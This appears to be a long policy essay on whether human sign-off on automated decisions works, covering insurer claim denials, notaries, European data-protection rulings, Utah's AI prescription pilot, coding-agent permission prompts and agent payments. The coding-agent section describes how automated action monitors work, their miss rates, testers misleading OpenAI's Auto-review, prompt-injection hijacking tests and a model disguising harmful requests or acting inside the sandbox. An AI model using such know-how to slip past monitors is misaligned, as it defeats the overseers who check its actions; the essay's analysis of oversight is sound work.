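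An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless the patient appeals, whereas the firm with the faulty brake parts bore some of the loss. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it had been necessary.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine tests, and that the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was incorrect. It also pointed out that the patients had already received their care, so the decisions only determined who paid. It declined to answer detailed questions about the figures.

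Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. According to Courthouse News, it dismissed the claims of three patients whose bills, by Cigna's account, had not gone through PXDX. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PXDX is an "algorithm". In August 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence and asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). No court had yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

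#### What California now requires of the doctor

California already allowed only a licensed clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) requires that clinician to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. When an insurer refuses a request, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such denial individually.

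California's ban still lets software approve care. This is sensible, because insurers already have a financial reason to avoid wrongful approvals. The law requires a person only for denials, where a mistake harms the patient and the insurer has less financial reason to prevent it.

SB 1120 is still weak on time, because it gives insurers deadlines for their decisions but sets no minimum time for a review. A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, described Cigna dashboards that listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance. Some doctors complained that they could not do the job well in that time. Reviewing the file for four minutes is far better than deciding in a second without it, but a regulator will have to compare the decisions with the patients' records to know whether four minutes is enough.

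### Why notaries survived the move to video

Notarization was a second safeguard for GMAC's affidavits, and it failed too. An American notary establishes who is signing and that they are doing so willingly, but does not check whether the document is true. GMAC's notaries could not do this for Stephan because he wasn't there when they notarized his affidavits. About six notaries worked in his own department, and their certificates falsely stated that he had appeared before them, according to Justia's *Bradbury v. GMAC Mortgage, LLC*.

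The notary's job has survived the move to online signing. In 2012, Virginia became the first state to allow notarisation by video, and more than 40 states now permit it. Typically, the signer holds an identity document up to a camera. Software checks the document and may show the signer questions based on their credit history. The notary then talks to the signer and watches them sign.

Video notarisation removed most of the delay but kept the notary, because the slow part was getting everyone into the same room. Several states cap the fee for an online notarisation at about $25, which hardly matters in the sale of a $400,000 house. A seller gains nothing by skipping the notary, because land registries generally refuse a deed without the notary's certificate. Courts also accept notarised documents as genuine without further proof. The notary's signature is valuable because the law gives it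 these effects and because the notary is supposed to have no stake in the deal.

Software now does much of the identity check, but the notary can still notice that an elderly seller seems confused or that someone off camera is telling her what to say. It is hard to know how often notaries stop a sale for such reasons, so the job's usefulness is less clear than its legal protection. Video makes it easier for an investigator to check whether the signer appeared, because state rules generally require a recording of the session. Cox had to question Stephan under oath to find that out.

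German notaries must read certain documents aloud to the parties and explain the legal consequences. Since August 2022, founders have been able to set up a common type of private company by video, but the notary still reads the document to them. A busy notary could read it badly, but having to read each document aloud limits how quickly a notary can process them.

### How European courts look behind the person

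Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A refused loan usually counts. The law makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that other legislation authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, people can generally give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

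A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. European regulators anticipated this in guidelines adopted in 2018, which require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that the law gives no guidance on judging the quality of a review afterward. The guidelines provide some, but courts must still work out what the person actually did.

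#### The credit score that was already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the question in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

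The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If the score did not count as a decision, the bank could say its employee had decided, SCHUFA could say the bank had decided, and the applicant would have no one to ask for a real review.

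The ruling makes it harder to use a person at the end of a process to hide an automated step in the middle. The test depends on how people use the score in practice, so the ruling applies differently to a bank whose staff often depart from the score than to one whose staff almost never do. Even if staff follow the score because it is good, the score still determines the outcome, and the applicant's rights should apply to it.

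#### Uber's review team

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged signs of fraud. The drivers argued that this amounted to dismissal by algorithm. Uber replied that its specialists had investigated each case and that at least two of them had to agree to a deactivation. In March 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted this account and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

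The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came to the opposite conclusion in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not talked to the drivers before deactivating their accounts, and it had not adequately explained its reviewers' qualifications or knowledge. The Court of Appeal differed from the first court mainly in wanting evidence that people had used the procedure to make a decision, not just that the procedure existed.

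Together with the American cases, the appeal ruling suggests how a court can tell a real review from a formality. The court can check time records to see whether the reviewer could have read the file, and logs to see whether they opened it. The company can explain whether the reviewer had the training to spot an error and the power to act on it, and whether they ever used that power. No single fact is decisive, since a careless reviewer could spend ten minutes on every case. But a company that keeps none of this evidence would struggle to prove, if it had to, that its reviewers made the decisions.

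#### Britain changes the default

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now use software alone to make most significant decisions, as long as they tell people about it and let them object, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive information, such as health data.

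The same Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. So Britain wrote a stronger test of human review into its law while requiring review beforehand in fewer cases. A company still can't avoid giving customers their rights over automated decisions by having an employee who only clicks to approve them.

The British approach relies on people to ask for a review. That saves a lot of work if most automated decisions are right, and a reviewer who sees only disputed cases may pay more attention to each. But Cigna expected 95% of its patients not to appeal. A right to human review protects few people if most don't know about it or decide that a few hundred dollars isn't worth the trouble.

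### Utah tries prescription renewals without a doctor

A patient who takes the same blood-pressure pill for years normally needs a licensed clinician to authorise each new prescription. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which software from the company Doctronic may do this instead. The state kept its signature rule, but *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that it agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic while the company follows a contract with safety and privacy terms. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* says the agreement lasts 12 months.

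The contract covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. The software can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The trial excludes high-risk drugs. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) adds that the software verifies the patient's identity, checks whether the drug might be unsafe and sends uncertain cases to a clinician. Doctors review its output for the first 250 patients.

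In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in six or seven of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewal and the doctor disagreed. A doctor might disagree because the drug was dangerous or because the patient was due for a routine blood test, so this figure does not measure harm. To judge it, we would also need to know how often two doctors disagree about the same request.

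The sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The doctors do seem to have examined the cases, since they rejected 9% of the recommended renewals. But a doctor was still checking the software's work when Fierce Healthcare reported the results, so the results are evidence about the quality of the software's recommendations, not about what happens to patients when nobody reviews those recommendations.

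Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the trial had blindsided them. Their board wrote to the state's AI office in April. One dispute is over what information the software can access. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's medical record, comparing the benefits of access with the information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions.

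That comparison is fair, and it can be evidence against the old rule as well as for the new software. If a busy doctor normally approves a renewal after glancing at a list of drugs, removing the doctor loses little. But this would also be a reason to give both the doctor and the software better records. The trial will be most informative if Utah compares the software both with doctors working in a hurry and with doctors who have the patient's record and the time to read it.

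### Whether a required person can do more harm than good

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee software in government. Green argues that people often can't do what these policies expect. They may defer to a bad recommendation or override a good one. The policies also make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can buy a system that it could not otherwise justify, promise that a human will check it, and blame that human when something goes wrong.

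Cigna's denial letters show the danger outside government. A patient whose denial letter is signed by a doctor will probably assume that a doctor considered the case. More people might have appealed if the refusal had been openly automated. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that human review is nonetheless becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

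Green would require an agency, before adopting the software, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that any human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. This would be slow, and a private company has no obvious equivalent of a public vote. But the demand for evidence would be easy to apply elsewhere, for instance by testing whether an insurer's doctors catch known errors slipped into the claims they review.

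The foreclosure and insurance cases support only part of Green's argument. Stephan could have read the affidavits, and Cigna's doctors could have opened the files, if their employers had given them time. New York's experience suggests that signers become more careful when they have something to lose. Green's harder problem is that some reviewers have enough time and do their best but still can't tell when the software is wrong. Threatening them with punishment won't help much, and may make them refuse everything.

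Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, offer a different answer, though not in reply to Green. They criticise what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to fix an algorithm's weakness and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. The combination may instead have new weaknesses, such as a bored reviewer or a confusing handover.

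One proposed remedy is to decide what the person is there for and then regulate the person and the machine as one system. A person might be there to correct errors, stop the system in an emergency, explain a decision, treat someone with respect, take the blame or slow things down. These jobs need different conditions. Someone who corrects errors needs information and time, while someone who explains a decision to a patient needs to understand the reasons and be available to talk.

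This helps explain why the rule for insurers failed. Lawmakers wanted a doctor to correct errors, but much of the benefit to patients came from the cost and delay of involving one, which discouraged petty denials. When Cigna made the doctor's part almost instant, it removed the delay without getting errors corrected. A law meant to discourage petty denials could have charged insurers a fee for each one, without requiring a doctor's signature.

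Green is right that naming a role does not prove that anyone can perform it. But a rule can specify the errors a person must catch, such as wrong delivery dates, and a test with planted errors can then show whether the person catches them. If the person misses most of them, or a program catches more, the company should redesign the job or give it to the program.

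## Human approval of AI agents' actions in software work

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before it changed files or ran commands. No law required this, so Anthropic could hand the approvals to an automated check just by changing a setting.

In software work, the person approving actions usually stood between an agent and a computer, not between two agents. Even in the mode where Claude Code asks before most actions, it can start a second agent without asking, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Software work is still the best-measured recent case of people approving an AI system's actions, because the companies that sell coding agents can count what their users approve and test those users with a fake request.

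### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. If the developer asks it to fix a failing test, it may need to run the tests, change a file and run the tests again. Before each step, the software around the agent can show the developer the proposed action and wait for a decision. The developer can typically allow it once, allow that kind of action from then on, or refuse. After a refusal, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task.

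Coding agents differ in when they ask for human approval. By default, Claude Code originally asked before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks before doing anything outside it, such as using the internet. In an example from OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions crossed the sandbox boundary.

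Approval prompts don't always give developers enough information to judge a command. Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved prompts that showed a command without making its effects clear.

### Users turned the prompts off first

Many users had stopped approving individual actions before Anthropic offered a replacement for manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

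Other users kept the approval prompts but wrote rules that made them nearly useless. Some let any Python program run without approval, even though such a program can delete files or send them to a stranger. OpenAI found a sizable minority of its own staff doing the same with Codex. One person had permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with all checks off (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

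When prompts did appear, people nearly always said yes. The 97% approval rate mentioned earlier for Claude Code was up from 93% in March 2026 figures. Amazon found almost the same rate, 97.1%, for its coding agent Kiro (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). These rates don't prove either that users were careless or that they trusted the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that someone who keeps clicking "approve" may be tired, acting from habit or under pressure to deliver.

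Developers' own reports are better evidence of carelessness. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much respondents used agents. The sample was not representative, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too fast. But people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true figures could well be higher.

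Anthropic's usage data is more encouraging about experienced users, who interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Although people were steering the work, the data doesn't show that they would have stopped a dangerous command, which can finish before anyone has read it.

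### Software takes over the approvals

Anthropic launched its automated check, called auto mode, as a preview in the last week of March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

1. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check.
2. For most other actions, a fast filter decides whether to allow the action or flag it. It errs on the side of flagging.
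3. A slower review examines whatever the filter flagged and makes the final decision.
4. If the review blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

The check uses the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not use them to cause a bad decision. A human approver usually reads these explanations, and the bicycle buyer's agent showed how misleading they can be.

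In early tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be quite different. Anthropic said at the time that the check was a big improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

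The check became the default on individual and Team plans on 14 August. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also make the check the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Newer versions of Claude Code now start with the check turned on for every plan, unless a user or administrator has chosen otherwise.

OpenAI was working on the same idea at about the same time. *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex code, includes a change dated 7 March 2026 to an automated reviewer called the guardian. OpenAI released it to users in late April as Auto-review. With it on, Codex stopped to ask a person roughly 200 times less often. In OpenAI's example, three requests interrupted the user instead of 720. OpenAI made Auto-review optional, describing it in *Running Codex safely* as a feature that takes effect when turned on. In August, OpenAI added an "approve for me" option to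 the command-line version of Codex and removed an older "full-auto" one, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026).

Amazon added a similar check to Kiro on 10 November and left it off by default. The check currently runs on an Anthropic model and prompts the user when it can't reach a decision. It did so for about 2% of the actions it reviewed in a week of use inside Amazon.

### What 1,053 testers missed

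Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Approving the command did no harm, because only the prompt's text had changed.

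This is the test behind the catch rates given earlier, 13.6% for people and 89% for the check. Anthropic also published how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

These results suggest that adding a person to the check would have achieved very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The earlier cost example assumed that a person would catch 13.6% of what the check missed. At the testers' rate, a second review would be worth about $0.03 instead of $0.07.

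The testers also did worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the fall could reflect who was left, since the people who get through 50 prompts may also be those who click fastest.

#### How far to trust the result

The testers probably did worse than real users would. They were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, and they knew less about which commands belonged in the task. In the experiment described earlier, people refused 33% to 60% of overreaching actions. Better prompts may explain part of the difference, since the prompts in that experiment described each action to the user.

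Anthropic was also testing its own product against the human approval it was meant to replace. It had reason to prefer this result, and it designed the prompts that the testers found easy to ignore. The study compares the check with only one kind of human review, in which people read a stream of commands while doing other work. A specialist who reviewed five risky actions a day might do much better.

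Still, the gap is too large for these problems to explain entirely. Even if real users were four times as alert as the testers, they would catch only 54% of the dangerous commands, so only a study very favorable to people would show them doing better.

Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence. An AI model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the check. But Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so those users may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how often harm occurs in each mode overall.

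### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. One reason may be that a plan is written in terms developers care about, so they can judge it mainly by knowing what they want, whereas judging a command requires knowing what it will do to the computer.

The survey by Wu and colleagues supports this explanation. When developers stepped in, 65% said they did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they had asked it to. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

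The automated check also has trouble judging what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user might write "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) without intending the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user could settle this in seconds if asked. The testers in Anthropic's study couldn't draw on such knowledge because the projects weren't theirs, so the study may understate what a person can add to a check.

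The 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch. A developer loses little by rejecting a plan, since the agent has not done the work yet, and may reject a safe plan because they would like a different design. To find out how many people notice bad plans, we would need to plant some, as Anthropic did with bad commands.

Users may also not judge plans independently. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with Claude Code and recommend whether to continue a policy. At several points the analysts had two defensible choices, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The analysts went along with the agent on 86% of the analytical choices. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

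Either choice was reasonable here, so following the agent was not a mistake. But if a coin flip can largely settle what the analyst decides, the analyst's approval is weak evidence that another expert would have agreed. A user who rejects one plan and accepts the next may likewise be accepting whatever the agent argues for.

Showing people more of an agent's work doesn't necessarily make their checks more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the answers of an agent that browses the web. A new display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Each of the three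 studies had only 12 participants, so a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

A person therefore seems most useful for saying what the task is, answering questions when the instructions are unclear and deciding whether a large risk is worth taking. Similarly, 65% of the developers in the survey wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

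### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their argument, described earlier, that overseers' attention and skill fade as "oversight degrades the overseer". This decline leaves the person least prepared for the rare emergency they are there to handle.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make agents worse. Companies use people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well, and may train new models on them. If tired users approve short, confident plans, training will reward such plans whether or not they are good. Agents could then become better at getting approval as people become worse at judging their plans. This is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility and don't measure it in a real system.

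The evidence cited for the loss of ability varies in relevance. Research in which developers lost touch with the code they had to review, and assumed it was correct if it passed its tests, is more relevant than a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study shows that people get worse within a session, which a break might fix. Showing that they lose the skill itself would require testing the same developers repeatedly over months.

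One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise an action within a long plan that is already under way. This is harder, but people may still be able to learn it.

Besides training, rotation and pauses, Mitchell and colleagues suggest changing how people review. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, which might have helped the analysts who followed a coin flip. The software could group related actions and show all the resulting changes together. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected such lists of changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action in the survey without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Employers could also plant known errors, give reviewers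 a break after they miss one, and have people regularly do the work without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measures have drawbacks. Planted errors and timed reviews are a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to rate staff. Users may also dislike a tool that makes them stop and think. Another remedy is to keep the reviewer separate from whoever benefits from approval, but a developer working alone can't do this. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 incident, though, a human reviewer stopped a harmful change that an agent had submitted to a real software project.

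### Competition, convenience and safety

Convenience was probably the main reason users stopped approving agents' actions. They turned off approvals while the prompts were still the default, and no rival product forced them to. Amazon's customers complained that constant approvals disrupted their momentum, and 13.4% of Kiro sessions in Amazon's sample started with approvals off.

Convenience is hard to separate from the cost of people's time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the agents spent more time waiting for people than working, but that the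 study did not examine whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, so the waiting may matter less than it seems.

Competition between the companies probably made the change spread faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all released automated checks within eight months, and one Amazon employee praised Kiro's for closing "a major feature gap". Anthropic also promoted its check by comparing it with OpenAI's. In tests Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models through hidden instructions succeeded with its check on, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using OpenAI's check, Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check, so the models account for nearly all of the difference.

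The timing doesn't prove that competition caused the change. All three companies had users with the same complaint and had models that could do the reviewing. None has shown that it lost customers because of its approval prompts. A company with no rivals might have made the same change a little later, as AT&T did with its operators.

Safety was also a reason, because many users were choosing between an automated check and no check, and for them the check was clearly better. The argument is weaker for users who reviewed actions carefully, and the companies could have reduced approval fatigue in other ways, such as asking only about actions outside a sandbox. Safety therefore better explains why the companies replaced the prompts with a check instead of dropping them than why they removed the prompts at all.

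OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it can't be relied on to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. A tired human approver wouldn't necessarily do better, because they would face the same disguised request and wouldn't see the actions inside the sandbox either.

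People still make some decisions. Claude Code prompts the user before certain deletions of critical files even when the user has turned off most other checks, though users can disable that prompt too. In auto mode, the check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do that must leave the mode or run the command themselves. These requests are rare enough that a person might read them, but the company can change the product settings they depend on.

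## Rules for AI agents that buy, pay and contract with one another

As of late 2026, no general law in the United States, the European Union or Britain requires a person to approve a deal just because two AI agents made it. Some deals, such as a house sale that needs a notary, require a person no matter who negotiates them. European payment law comes closest to a general requirement, because it often makes payers prove who they are before money leaves their account. Financial regulators have begun to ask for human approval of agents' risky actions, mostly in guidance that firms don't have to follow.

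### Contracts that no person has read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. A federal law of 2000 likewise stops courts from rejecting a contract just because electronic agents formed it, as long as the agents' actions are legally attributable to the party who would be bound. Both laws were written long before language models, when programs mostly followed fixed instructions, such as reordering stock when it ran low. Courts may still have to decide what happens when an agent agrees to something its owner never considered.

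The 1999 act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a machine. If someone orders 100 lamps instead of 10 from a company's program, and the program gave them no chance to correct the error, they can cancel by acting promptly and returning the lamps. The rule probably doesn't help when both sides use agents, because no individual made the error.

EU consumer law has something closer to a signature rule. An online shop must get the buyer to acknowledge explicitly that an order creates a duty to pay, usually by pressing a button that says so. Otherwise, the order doesn't bind the consumer. But the rule assumes that the buyer is looking at the page, and the law doesn't spell out whether a shopping agent pressing the button counts as the consumer's acknowledgement. The protection doesn't apply to companies that buy from each other.

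### When the payer has to authenticate

In the EU, someone who starts an electronic payment generally has to pass "strong customer authentication", which requires two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the authentication must also produce a code specific to the amount and the payee, so that a thief can't reuse it for another purchase. Online shoppers usually see this as a request to confirm a payment in their bank's app. Britain kept a version of the rule after leaving the EU.

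An agent can't supply its owner's fingerprint, and an owner who gives it passwords and codes may bear the loss if someone misuses them. The rule therefore keeps a person involved in many purchases by agents. But lawmakers wrote it to prevent fraud, and touching a fingerprint sensor doesn't show that the payer has thought about the deal.

Banks and other payment firms can also skip authentication in several situations:

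| Exemption | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Small online payments | Up to €30 each, until they reach a total of €100 or a run of five |
| Low fraud risk | Up to €500, depending on the payment firm's fraud rate |
| Repeat payments | Same amount to the same payee, after the payer authenticates the first |
| Trusted payees | The payer authenticates when adding the payee to a list |
| Corporate payments | A dedicated system that consumers can't use, if the national regulator accepts its security |

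If the payer's bank doesn't ask for authentication, it generally has to cover any unauthorised payment, unless the payer acted fraudulently. So the bank can leave the person out, but it then pays for fraud that the person might have stopped. This arrangement combines a requirement for a person with an accountability rule, and gives the bank a reason to skip authentication only where fraud is rare.

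The corporate exemption is the most important one for dealings between companies' agents. Two manufacturers' purchasing agents could pay each other repeatedly through an exempt system without anyone authenticating a payment.

The requirement does not cover payments that the seller starts. A customer typically authenticates once, when agreeing to the arrangement, and the seller can charge the card later, as hotels and subscription services do. The customer can claim a refund within eight weeks if the agreement did not fix the amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected.

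These rules suit an agent that buys from the same shop every week better than one that shops around. Suppose someone in Germany tells an agent to buy any decent folding bike for under €60 by Friday. The law lets a payer authenticate a batch of payments at once, but only for a stated total and named payees, and the seller isn't known yet. The payment might qualify for the low-risk exemption. The seller could charge the card instead, but a regulator might object that the buyer's agent had started the payment. If neither option works, the agent has to find a bike and then ask the buyer to come back and authenticate the payment.

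### Approving a limit instead of a purchase

Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol for purchases with or without the buyer present. In the September 2025 version, a buyer who is present sees the final basket, with the items and the price, and approves it by signing a digital record called a cart mandate. The merchant also signs the basket, so in a dispute each side can show what the other agreed to.

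A buyer who expects to be away signs an intent mandate. It sets conditions, such as the kind of product, the highest price and an expiry date, and the agent may buy anything that meets them. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the buyer's bank that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present. A merchant who is unsure what the buyer wanted can ask them to return and confirm.

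The intent mandate also includes the agent's restatement of the buyer's request, so the buyer can correct a misunderstanding before signing. But like the bicycle buyer's summary of the bargaining, the restatement contains only what the agent chose to write. A signature proves that the buyer accepted those words, but not that they noticed what was missing.

Visa and Mastercard announced schemes for card payments by AI agents in April 2025. Both schemes replace the card number with a token, a substitute credential tied to a particular agent, so that the cardholder can cut off the agent without cancelling the card. Visa's scheme also lets cardholders set spending limits and conditions, and authenticates cardholders on their own devices. The companies set these rules and can change them, much as Anthropic changed the default in its coding tool.

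Setting a limit is much less work for the buyer. A household whose agent makes 40 purchases a month could replace 40 approvals with one monthly limit of €600. The limit caps the loss, but the agent could still waste the whole €600. If it bought the wrong size of water filter every week, each payment would still count as authorised, so the bank would have no duty to refund it as fraud. Buckingham Capital Consulting's *AI Agents and Payments Regulation 2026*, a guide for financial technology firms, describes payments within preset limits as a different regulatory problem from ordinary automation, because existing British rules mostly assume that an identifiable customer gives the instruction.

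Most people still make payments themselves rather than leaving them to AI agents. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations, and that companies were working to automate the final step. Breeden listed consent to multiple transactions and who pays for mistakes among the biggest issues for regulators.

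The British government plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, will also consider whether agent payments need new rules, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). Until the rules change, payment firms have to work out how the existing ones apply. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) advises them to check whether their permissions, audit trails and oversight are good enough.

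### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI, requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It doesn't require a person to approve each action. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

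The act does require human approval in one situation, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. Lawmakers could have required similar approval for high-risk systems in general, but they chose not to.

Article 14 also covers few of the agents that trade with each other. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system counts as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas. These include education, employment and access to essential services such as credit. An agent that buys brake parts for a factory or haggles over a bicycle doesn't normally qualify.

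Suppose a borrower's agent applies for a loan and a bank's agent assesses the borrower's creditworthiness. That assessment makes the bank's agent high-risk under the EU AI Act, whether or not the borrower uses an agent. The borrower's agent is probably not high-risk. Article 14 of the Act would require the bank to be able to oversee its own agent, but nobody would have to read what the two agents sent each other. If the bank refused the loan, the borrower might have rights under Article 22 of the GDPR.

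Even this limited duty has not taken effect. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that the EU's member states approved in June postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

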